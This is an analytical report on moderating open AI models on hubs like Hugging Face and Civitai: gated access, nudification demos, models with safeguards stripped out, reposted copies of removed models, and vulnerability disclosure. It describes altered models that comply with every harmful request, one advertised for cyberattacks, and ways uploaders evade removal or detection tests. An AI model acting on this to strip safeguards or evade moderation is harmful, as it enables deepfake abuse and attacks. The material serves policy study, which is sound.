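But *Know Your Scientist* argues that identity checks are not enough by themselves, since they can't reveal that an approved user has gradually turned to misuse. The other two layers are meant to catch this, but they work only while the model runs on the provider's own server. For an open-weight model, the design therefore offers only a better identity check before users get access.

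A developer could combine the two by giving most users remote access and sending the weights only to the few laboratories that need to modify the model. By the leak formula, having fewer recipients would reduce the risk of a leak about as much as vetting them better. Another option is to control access to training data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, pairs NTI's framework with a proposal in *Science* for governing the biological data used to train models. Restricting that data would make it harder for someone else to build an equivalent ungated model, though it can't affect data that is already public.

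### Who bears the burden

Critics of verified access object that it will inconvenience honest academics, especially at poorer institutions, more than determined criminals. A criminal can keep trying until they get past one gate or find someone who already has, while a student at a small university may need one particular model for a thesis and have nobody to vouch for them. Independent researchers would do worst under *Know Your Scientist* because its first layer depends on belonging to an institution.

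The available evidence is anecdotal. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart reported that Meta had refused them access to one of its image models. They gave their affiliation as Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university, described a project on robots, and asked whether more information would help. Shao's request, also for academic work, got stuck even after Meta approved it. Two posts aren't enough to tell how often this happens or whether the refusals were mistaken. The obvious way to find out would be to look at refusal rates by country or type of institution, but neither Hugging Face nor Meta seems to publish them.

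The objection is convincing for the ordinary gates on general-purpose models, where a refusal delays an honest researcher by weeks but barely hinders a dishonest one, who can easily download a comparable model. It is weaker for the small number of biological tools that have no good substitute and could contribute to a large outbreak. That risk may justify turning away some legitimate users. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that developers of general-purpose models should decide how open to make each one by assessing its risks, not by treating openness as a goal in itself.

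Better design could also reduce the burden of gated access on researchers. NTI recommends transparent, consistently applied criteria and secure remote access that is easy to use. Remote access might even help poorer laboratories, which would no longer need expensive hardware to run a large model. It would be less useful to researchers who want to inspect the weights or adapt the model to local data, and they would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

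Applicants now have to show each developer separately that they qualify for access. A hub could instead verify a researcher once and let every developer of a high-risk model rely on the result, so a small university would go through the process only once. Hugging Face's software can already apply one approval to many models, but only if they all belong to the same organisation.

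## How model hubs decide what to remove

Developers control who can access their models, but the hub decides whether a model stays online. Hugging Face has given itself broad powers to remove content. It routinely scans files for malicious code, but it seems to rely heavily on complaints to deal with models that work as advertised and could harm people other than the user.

### Rules, reports and penalties

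Hugging Face's content policy covers everything on the site, including models, datasets, comments and Spaces, which are demos that run in a web browser. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to the April 2025 version archived by ConductAtlas.

Hugging Face's policy also bans terrorist content, sexual content involving minors and sexual content created without explicit consent, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes its bans on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Another clause archived by ConductAtlas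 lets Hugging Face moderate other types of content as machine learning advances.

Uploaders who breach Hugging Face's rules can lose the file or their account. The company can also "unrank" content, according to ConductAtlas, which presumably makes it harder to find. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

Labels are the mildest measure. Authors can tag a model "not for all audiences", which adds a warning that visitors can click through (ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging* quotes the rule). Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says the tag is meant to spare people violent or sexual content they didn't ask for. It doesn't stop anyone from using the model to turn a woman's photograph into a fake nude.

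Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that users can report a model by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describing the problem. The report opens a public discussion on the model's page, where the author can reply and others can join in. Some complaints are better made privately by emailing the company's safety team. For example, someone who finds a model made to imitate them may not want to draw attention to it.

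Hugging Face doesn't always delete what people report. In *Illegal or restricted content*, an employee who posts as no-mad flagged a demo after a private report about images in its gallery, but left its author able to edit it. The author could get the demo reinstated by removing the offending images or adding guardrails. In another case, no-mad told a demo's author that they were responsible for keeping it lawful even if they didn't control how people used it.

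### What the scans look for

Some model files contain code that runs when a user opens them, so a downloaded model can infect a computer. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how hubs deal with this. Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware and for passwords left in by accident. It also inspects pickle files, a common Python format that can hold executable code, and uses scanners from two outside security companies.

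Other hubs do less. Google's Kaggle doesn't publicly document scanning users' models for malware or unsafe pickle files. It relies mainly on standard file formats and on running models in an isolated environment. PyTorch Hub has no central store of files to scan, because it loads models directly from GitHub.

Scanning for malicious code is far from perfect. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in software for loading models, each of which could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. Hugging Face itself suffered an intrusion that began when a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in its system for processing uploads, according to Gil (2026, *Hugging Face*).

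Malware scanners are designed to protect the person who downloads a file. A model that produces fake nudes can pass every scan because its file does not harm the user's computer. To find out what the model can do, the hub would have to run it, try a range of requests and decide which results were unacceptable. Hugging Face does not appear to do this routinely.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) compared 11 hubs as they stood in November 2023. Nine had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than how people used models and what the models produced. Four of the 11 accepted models only through a form or by email, which gave staff a chance to look at a model before it went online.

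Civitai ran every uploaded image through an automated classifier and promised that a person would review new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. But it relied on uploaders to mark the models, and someone making fake pornography of an acquaintance would be unlikely to do so.

### Why models are hard to moderate

A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to judge because a model both contains content and works as an open-ended tool.

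A model contains content in that people can extract parts of its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine what it has learned into something that wasn't in the data, such as a real person's voice saying words they never spoke. A moderator can't see any of this by opening the file, and may not find out until people are already using the model.

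As a tool, a model can do many things that its developer never considered. A hub therefore has to decide which uses count:

- The *intended* use is what the developer says the model is for, or what its name and description imply.
- The *realised* use is what people have actually done with it.
- The *potential* use is what it could do, given its abilities.

Gorwa and Veale compare judging a model by its intended, realised or potential use to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest to check, since a moderator only has to read the model's page. Software can do some of this reading. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), for example, used metadata from these pages to study thousands of downloadable models on Hugging Face and Civitai. Most evidence of realised use is outside the hub, and judging potential use takes testing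 and some foresight.

Hugging Face's 2023 policy covered content "created for" certain ends, content "used" for them, and content that "promotes" high-risk activities. Mixing these standards gives moderators a lot of freedom but leaves uploaders unsure which one will apply.

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a message board notorious for far-right abuse. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to run a chatbot that posted on the same board more than 30,000 times. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser.

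Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case, although its terms allowed it to remove anything at its sole discretion. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser demo. Staff eventually blocked access completely, after failing to find a licence or gate that would guarantee the model was used only for research.

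One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the model did have a legitimate use in research on detecting toxic speech. But the case was easier to decide than most because Kilcher had already demonstrated the misuse in public, so staff did not need to predict it.

In 2021 GitHub removed code that showed how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Hackers were already using the flaws widely. Security researchers were angry, partly because Microsoft owned GitHub and partly because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available, so that others can study the flaw and test for it.

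GitHub then drafted a rule against malware tools that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower rule against using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware in attacks. In effect, GitHub went from judging how code could be used to judging how it was being used. The narrower rule protects research well but does little about people who download the code and attack from elsewhere.

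In 2023 Civitai banned images of real people in "any mature or suggestive context". It still hosted models that imitated celebrities and models that made pornography, and users could easily combine them. A moderator who looked at just one of these models might have found nothing wrong.

Civitai later adopted a much simpler rule and stopped hosting models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them after changing its policy in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, although many soon reappeared elsewhere. Under the new rule, moderators need to know only whether a model depicts a real person, but the rule also excludes harmless fan art.

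Hugging Face has also enforced licence terms that other people wrote. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing, on the grounds that the licence of an underlying program prohibited political activities. Gorwa and Veale could not tell who had complained, and they point out that many countries would treat such a model as legitimate satire. If a hub promises to enforce any licence, a developer with eccentric views can decide what other people may publish there.

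### The AI Forensics audit

In July 2026, as the EU prepared to ban apps that digitally undress people, the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the most detailed audit so far of Hugging Face's safeguards against non-consensual intimate images. The audit studied demos on the platform in three ways.

They first looked for filters in up to 100 of the most-liked demos for each of 14 kinds of generative task, collected on 25 June. They used a language model to check the source code of the demos that produced images or video. In that review, 3% had code to check the output before showing it, and none had code to check the user's request or uploaded picture.

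The language model may have misread some of the code. A demo might also send requests to an outside service with its own filter, which may not show in the demo's code. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most popular demos would still have no visible filter.

A missing filter matters less if the underlying model refuses the request or can't carry it out. The second test therefore covered nine models behind the image-editing demos that Hugging Face ranked highest. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in plain words to remove the clothing. Seven complied. The sample was small, and the researchers didn't try to trick the two that didn't comply, but the result shows that someone with no special skill could do this with widely used, general-purpose editors.

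The third test measured demand. AI Forensics set up its own image-editing demos, which recorded requests but always returned an error message. In a week, the demos received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of all the requests, 73% were sexual. About 650 of these, or 83%, were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of the targets were women. Another 6.7% of the sexual requests, roughly 50, targeted a child.

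Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such demos because they hadn't advertised theirs for adult use. That is plausible for demos that openly offer sexual images, but less clearly so for ordinary editors. Some people may have reworded failed requests, and removing exact duplicates would not correct for that. To protect privacy, they recorded no accounts or IP addresses, so they can't say how many people used the demo. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. But only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable, so a filter that protected only celebrities would have missed nearly everyone pictured.

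The audit behind the 3% figure counted filters that the demos' developers had written. It did not measure how many demos Hugging Face had removed, or how quickly it acted on complaints. However, The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) described the figure as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy.

### How Hugging Face responded

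AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publication and incorporated some of the company's feedback. WIRED quoted Bouchaud as saying that the danger was "not an empty threat", since people were already using the site this way. Two days after the audit came out, a senator questioned in a letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) what, if anything, Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children.

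Hugging Face had described its approach a year earlier, when the AI news site Transformer asked about models that made sexual images of celebrities. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", including content that users reported. She didn't answer when also asked whether the company searched for such models itself, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

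Transformer then sent a list of links. Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up, including one that made videos of an actress and referred to a film released when she was 15. It also hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders. Transformer reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that in June 2026 most of the users from that investigation still appeared to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone.

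An uploader who loses a few files but keeps the account, followers and remaining models has little reason to stop, because *L*, the loss from refusal in the inequality given earlier, stays low. Hugging Face could raise *L* without new detection technology by suspending people who repeatedly upload models that clearly break its rules.

### Whether the hub could test demos itself

Some people responded to the audit by arguing that Hugging Face can't moderate demos because they can contain any code users write. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, reply that most of the popular demos are similar enough to test automatically. Of the site's 55 top trending image-editing demos, 83% used the same software framework, which normally lets other programs send requests and receive results.

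Bouchaud and Faddoul built a system that flags a demo if its output is sexualised and the face in the output matches the face in the original picture. A nudity detector alone would not be enough, because people also make sexual images with consent or of people who don't exist. By August, the system had found several demos on Hugging Face that could digitally undress anyone.

They admit that the method has gaps. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be, and some users asked for degrading images that contained no nudity. The test would also miss a demo that makes fake images of a celebrity from a name instead of an uploaded picture. A demo's developer could probably also learn to recognise the test picture, or change the model after passing.

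A more serious difficulty is that the test measures potential use. Seven of the nine leading models in the audit would have failed a similar test, so if Hugging Face removed every demo that failed, it might lose most of its popular image editors. Requiring a filter after a failure would make more sense. Hugging Face already asks for guardrails when someone complains about a demo, and it could do the same after a failed test, starting with the most popular demos.

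The Next Web sets out the case against holding Hugging Face responsible for its users' behaviour. Hugging Face doesn't build the tools or sell them for this purpose, and holding it responsible could make GitHub and every cloud company responsible too. On this view, safeguards belong in the models and in the law. The argument is stronger when applied to files than to demos. Hugging Face can't control a model once it has been downloaded, but many demos run on its own servers, where it can switch them off or require a filter.

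### Models with their safeguards removed

Hugging Face hosts many open-weight models that users have altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating this, according to Stokel-Walker's Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the hub's 2.9 million models. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so the count leaves out altered models that they didn't tag as such.

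In early October Hugging Face took down one such model, a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. In November the same uploader still had another altered version of GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions to download it. Other uploaders' models also remained, including some they openly promoted for offensive hacking. One uploader reported testing a model by having it write working malware.

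Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. Staff may have acted on a complaint about that model and not seen the rest, or they may have a rule that outsiders can't work out from the results. Either way, an uploader who wanted to comply would learn little from the decision.

In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could develop working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone. These results show what somebody could do with the model, but not how many attacks it has contributed to or how many of those attackers got it from Hugging Face.

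### Where "designed for" harm begins

Hugging Face bans content "designed" to break into systems, but removing a model's safeguards does not by itself prove that the model was designed for that purpose. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Some people have good reasons to want such a model, and one that refuses everyone equally gets in their way. A security tester may need working attack code to find out whether a client's network is vulnerable, and a researcher may need hateful text to train a system that detects it.

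Critics reply that a public hub serves far more people than just testers and researchers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he sees a difference between that and offering anyone models with the safeguards already removed, and he called the hub "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Like the case for gates, this argument is mainly about casual users.

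GitHub's experience with attack code supports the first side up to a point. GitHub hosts toolkits of known exploits, which defenders and criminals both use, and few security professionals would want them removed. But an exploit becomes nearly useless once a company fixes the flaw and its customers install the update. A model that can write new exploits doesn't go out of date in the same way, and it may also help with fraud or harassment.

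Which models a hub removes depends on the test it applies. Suppose three people upload versions of the same capable model. The first removes the safeguards and writes only that the model answers every question. The second uploads identical weights and advertises them for breaking into computers. The third also removes the safeguards, trains the model on attack code, and describes it as a coding assistant. A moderator who judged by the description would remove only the second version, even though its weights are identical to the first's and the third is probably the most dangerous.

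A moderator who judged models by what they can do would remove all three. The moderator might then have to remove the original model too, because a skilled user could strip out its safeguards in the same way. Few people would accept the removal of a model with thousands of ordinary uses.

The October removal seems to have been based on the model's description. Removing models on that basis has some value, because a description that advertises a model for cyberattacks helps the wrong people find it and leaves little doubt about its purpose. But an uploader can easily evade the rule by deleting a few words and posting the same files again. The outside option, *O*, is therefore the same hub with a blander description, which is worth nearly as much as the original page.

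A better test would be to look at what the uploader changed and compare the result with the original model. If someone trained a model on attack code and it became much better at attacks, that would be reasonable evidence that it was designed for them, whatever the uploader claimed. If the uploader only removed the model's safeguards, the hub could keep the files available but turn off browser demos, lower the model's ranking and require manual approval for downloads. Hugging Face rejected gated access for GPT-4chan because there was no guarantee that only researchers would get through. That standard is too strict if the aim is to deter casual users, though one approved user could still leak the files, as happened with LLaMA.

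Hugging Face could feasibly take a first look at the 6,500 models that uploaders have already tagged. At ten minutes each, this would take about 1,100 hours, or a little over six months of one person's work, compared with more than 480,000 hours for every model on the site. But uploaders would have less reason to tag their models honestly if a tag led to a review.

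## What happens to models after a hub removes or restricts them

After a hub deletes a model, people who already have the files can keep using them and post them elsewhere. Two studies from September 2026 counted these reposted copies, one for language models and one for image models. Both found many, but neither measured how much a removal reduces use.

### What a deletion leaves behind

Some copies are identical to the original apart from the name. Others are compressed versions, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a laptop, or merged models, which combine the weights of two or more models. Deleting the original page does not remove any of these. A gate that the developer adds after release has the same weakness, because it covers only the original page.

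A model can also collect many downloads before anyone acts. In May 2025, the month Civitai announced its ban on models of real people, Hawkins and colleagues reported almost 35,000 variants of deepfake models on public hubs. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, an average of about 430 times each, though some were surely repeat downloads.

Most of these models are adapters, add-on files that change what a larger image model produces. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found that 96% of 231,252 models from Civitai were adapters. About 15% of the adapters, or roughly 33,000, imitated a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues note that making one now takes little time, computing power or expertise, so people can replace a deleted adapter even if nobody kept a copy.

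### Copies of language models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers language models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. The researchers searched for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. This gave them 17,727 candidates, and they analysed those published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. That left 12,360 repositories (a repository is a page on the hub together with its files):

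| Type | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Harmful datasets | 178 |

Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The total is nearly twice the July count that Stokel-Walker reported, which covered only tagged models.

Originals have about 2.4 compressed versions each on average, but the distribution is very uneven. Other accounts made about 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average fewer than two, and many probably have none.

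At least 1,055 accounts produced original models. Of these, 61% posted only one, while 22 accounts posted 31% of the originals. Redistribution was more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts posted compressed versions, but three of them posted 52% of those versions, and the largest posted 36%. Only 24% of the accounts that produced originals also redistributed models.

10a Labs concluded that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability". This goes further than the evidence, which shows that many copies exist but not how a model's availability changes after its original disappears. The closest thing to a test came after data collection, when the second-largest redistributor's account and its 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face. The paper says that copies persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of the 936 are still available.

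10a Labs made no formal recommendations, but it called redistribution the ecosystem's "narrowest point" and argued that changes at a few of the redistributing accounts would affect availability more than similar action against producers.

The researchers also searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to such models, and found 1,643. Over a third were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. The researchers classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

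Removing a model from Hugging Face might not affect many of these applications. Of their instructions, 43% mention Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own model library, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before a surge in new models, and 10a Labs inferred that developers care more about how easily they can install a model than about how many exist.

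### Civitai's ban and the archive

After Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies, it gave uploaders a short period before removing their models of real people. Users had already started organising to save the models, and by July 2025 their chat channel had hundreds of members. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, using a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic had compiled. The list included each file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents.

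The copies that 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of the 50,000 or more models that Civitai had deleted, or about 15% if the true total was closer to the 33,000 adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data. Both figures are rough, the archivists were still working at the time, and other sites may also have had copies. Still, most of the deleted models had apparently not reached Hugging Face after two months.

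It was unclear whether Hugging Face's rules covered the newly uploaded models. 404 Media pointed out that its policy did not explicitly ban models of real people, and that such models produce sexual content only if someone uses them that way. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) considered models made for sexual images of celebrities a clear breach of the policy. Transformer found one such model, of a teenage-looking actress, that Hugging Face had hosted for almost five months. It was gone by June 2026, but Transformer found many similar models still on the site.

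In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined the archive and seven other hubs about a year after the ban. They collected 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. This definition is broad, and many of the models were probably allowed on the hub that hosted them. About 76% were for sexual or nude content and 38% for copyrighted characters and similar material, with some overlap. GPT-5 did the sorting here too, but two experts checked a sample of 500 and found its answers 90% accurate.

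The archive accounted for 8,318 of these models. It publishes no content policy and mostly lists models and links to files on other sites. Wang and colleagues followed its links to Hugging Face and found that 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 different files to 942 repositories. They also found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that people could still get through the archive.

Those 997 are 12% of the archive's entries in the study. The share of removed models that survived is a different figure, and calculating it would require a list of everything Civitai had removed, including models that left no trace.

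The study also reports that hubs had mirrored 41% of the models from elsewhere, but 85% of those mirrored models are the archive's entries, which are all copies by design. On the other seven hubs, only about 9% of models were labeled as coming from another site, though some hubs may not label copies at all.

The study also found a burst of activity on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its general content rules and some weeks before it banned models of real people. Nearly half of all the study's models from that month appeared on the archive that day. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers were choosing a more tolerant platform, but a one-day burst looks more like a bulk import by archivists. Developers don't seem to have abandoned Civitai, where the study counted 451 new models in April and 446 in May.

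### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a model has *n* copies, and moderators remove each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − *r*^*n*

With ten copies and a 90% chance of removing each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The table gives the chance of survival for other cases:

| Copies | Each removed with probability 50% | 90% | 99% |
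|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 96% | 26% |

Removing most copies of a widely copied model may keep casual users from finding it, even if one obscure copy survives. The formula counts that outcome as a complete failure, which is why these numbers make removal look nearly hopeless. The expected number of survivors is *n* × (1 − *r*), so in the ten-copy example moderators would leave one copy on average.

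Copies are also rarely independent. If the ten copies belong to two accounts, and the hub has a 90% chance of finding and suspending each account, the chance that any copy survives falls to 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. But if one copy is on a site that never removes anything, the model stays available however reliably the other sites remove their copies.

### Whether fewer copies mean less use

Like Bengio and colleagues, Kamachee and colleagues expect removal to deter casual users even if determined ones find a copy. As evidence, they cite an analysis of online piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although the pirated material was still online. They expect a similar effect with fake nudes because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

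The comparison is imperfect because people who give up on a pirated film can buy the film legally, but there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. A teenager who can't find one model will either give up or try another, such as one of the ordinary image editors that failed the AI Forensics test.

Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, provides more direct evidence, although it concerns a change to a model rather than a removal. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0 in November 2022. Users could have trained the model further on such images, but few did. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images, they got 128 results for version 2 and at least 179,000 for version 1. They also found 186 explicit models based on version 2 and 37,075 based on version 1.

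So a moderate obstacle deterred nearly everyone from using version 2. But people could keep using version 1, and a later version, SDXL, produced over 300,000 results. Kamachee and colleagues add that other differences between the versions may explain part of the gap. By the same logic, deleting one of many similar models would mostly send users to the others, while deleting nearly all the models of a particular person could meaningfully help that person.

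Nobody seems to have published a comparison of downloads before and after a hub removed a model. In *Monet*, download counts are highest for models on the archive, averaging about 23,000, but they probably include downloads from the original hubs, so they can't show how removal affects downloads. Hugging Face could run the comparison with its internal records, which it has shared with Longpre and colleagues for other research. It would need to track downloads of the remaining copies of each deleted model for a few months and compare them with downloads of similar models it had left alone.

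### A small number of uploaders

Removal is easier to enforce when a few people upload most of the copies, which is often the case. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts, which had uploaded an average of nine of these files each. A moderator who spent ten minutes on each of the 942 repositories would need about 157 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. In 2025, Transformer found that a few users seemed to have uploaded much of the celebrity collection, and one of them mentioned the archive project in their profile.

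By suspending one account, Hugging Face could remove more than a third of the compressed versions of language models that 10a Labs counted. It would also lose a good deal of harmless material, since about a fifth of that account's output was ordinary models. Models without safeguards were incidental to the third-largest redistributor's collection of more than 26,000 models. The archive's image files raise the same problem. Two repositories held identical sets of 9,982 files, of which Wang and colleagues had identified only 365 as harmful. Deleting individual files before suspending anyone would limit the loss of harmless material.

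Other people might also take over. The largest redistributor works partly from public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. Those users could take their requests to one of the thousand or so other accounts that do the same work. It would be useful to know how many of the vanished account's 936 models have since reappeared under other names.

A single large clean-up would not last, because producers keep posting new models. They posted about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. At the later rate, they could replace all 3,471 originals in just over ten months. Hugging Face could still keep the most popular models hard to find if it repeated the clean-up regularly.

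### Sharing fingerprints between hubs

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share fingerprints of models that break their rules, keep track of copies, and tell one another when they remove something. Technology companies already share lists of fingerprints for known images of child sexual abuse, but there doesn't appear to be an equivalent list for model files.

A hub that removed a model would add the model's fingerprint and the reason for the removal to the list. The other hubs would check the list against the files they already host and against new uploads, and their moderators would decide what to do with any match. 404 Media's investigation suggests the technical part is feasible, since one reporter with a spreadsheet located thousands of copies. Hugging Face could have made the same comparison across its whole site.

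A fingerprint identifies one exact file, so it works best for the image archive, whose users want to preserve the originals. Compressed language models are different files from the originals, so a hub would have to trace them through the information on their pages. That information is often useful. 10a Labs could tell whether the underlying model came from a Chinese, Western or other developer for about 94% of the repositories, though identifying the particular model is harder.

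Hubs would also have to agree on what belongs on the list. In Wang and colleagues' reading, all seven hubs with a content policy prohibit or restrict models that imitate real people, but only three restrict sexualised poses, the largest subcategory in the study. If every hub automatically deleted whatever another had removed, the strictest rules would apply everywhere, and one moderator's mistake could remove a legitimate model from every hub. A narrower list, limited to sexual models of real people or children, would avoid most of these disputes.

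The list could also go to companies that run models for customers. Wang and colleagues found that two such services offered 3,930 of the models they studied, which users can run without downloading anything. The archive would presumably not take part, but it relies on other sites to store its files. If Hugging Face deleted the 3,820 files that the archive links to, the archive could still list those models, but many of its download links would stop working.

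## Coordinated disclosure of flaws and the role of venues

Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, or the details of a security flaw once someone has published them. Security researchers therefore try to act before publication. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. The practice works fairly well for ordinary software, mostly without a gatekeeper, but parts of it fit AI models badly.

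### From report to publication

A typical case has five steps:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real.
3. The vendor writes a repair and tests it.
4. A deadline runs from the first report, whether or not the repair is ready.
5. The finder publishes, ideally after users have installed the repair.

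When a vendor never answers, the finder can warn the vendor and publish anyway, or ask a coordinator for help. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and contact the vendor themselves.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline for publishing a flaw, even if no fix exists. CERT/CC will negotiate the deadline and may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to an established standard.

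Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 extra days, and the team then publishes on day 120. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

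In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial of one more step (Willis, 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. The change is meant to shorten the delay between a vendor fixing a component and the companies that use it in their products passing the fix on. Google maintains that the early notice won't help attackers. CyberScoop noted that it may increase public pressure on vendors with unfixed flaws.

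### Why vendors respond to a deadline

No venue has to refuse anything for this to work, because the finder can publish without anyone's permission. Let *c* be the vendor's cost of repairing the flaw in time, *D* the damage to the vendor if the flaw becomes public unrepaired, and *t* the chance that the finder really will publish. A self-interested vendor makes the repair when

*t* × *D* > *c*

Suppose a repair costs 2 and an unrepaired public flaw would cost the vendor 20. If the vendor thinks there is only a 5% chance of publication, the expected damage is 1, so it gives the report low priority. If publication is certain, the expected damage is 20. A fixed deadline raises the perceived chance of publication, *t*, by making publication the default, which is why Google Project Zero (2019) states the deadline in every report it sends. The vendor also can't choose a more patient finder the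 way a researcher can submit a paper to another conference.

When Project Zero revised its policy for 2020, it reported that vendors were fixing 97.7% of flaws within its 90-day deadline, according to a quote in Security Magazine. This is encouraging but doesn't show how much the deadline contributed, because vendors would have fixed some flaws anyway. Project Zero also has Google's lawyers and reputation behind it, whereas a vendor might hope to frighten a student into silence, which would lower *t*.

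The best disclosure deadline depends partly on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.2% chance of finding it each day. The chance of discovery before publication is then about 9% over 45 days and 16% over 90. If better AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, these figures become 36% and 60%. Long waits therefore seem harder to justify as flaws become easier to find, unless repairs speed up too.

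### What security conferences require

The deadline puts pressure on the vendor but gives the finder no reason to wait for it. Finders mostly wait because they agree with the norm, want the vendor's goodwill or fear a lawsuit. Academic researchers also want publications, so conferences can give them another reason to wait.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) has the clearer rule for its 2027 meeting. It strongly recommends that authors tell vendors about flaws before submitting a paper. Those who haven't must explain why, describe their plan, and tell vendors by the deadline for answering reviewers' questions. The chairs will extend this deadline only in exceptional cases. S&P no longer accepts papers conditionally, so reviewers can treat a missing disclosure as a reason to reject. S&P won't consider a rejected paper again until a year after its original submission.

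USENIX Security had stricter rules in 2026 than it has now. Every paper needed an ethics appendix, and the chairs could desk-reject a paper if the appendix was missing or inadequate. In its guidelines, USENIX expected authors to report flaws as soon as they discovered them, unless they had strong reasons to wait. It also expected them to name everyone they had told and describe what happened. It warned that it might reject papers whose authors had neither reported flaws before submission nor argued convincingly for a delay.

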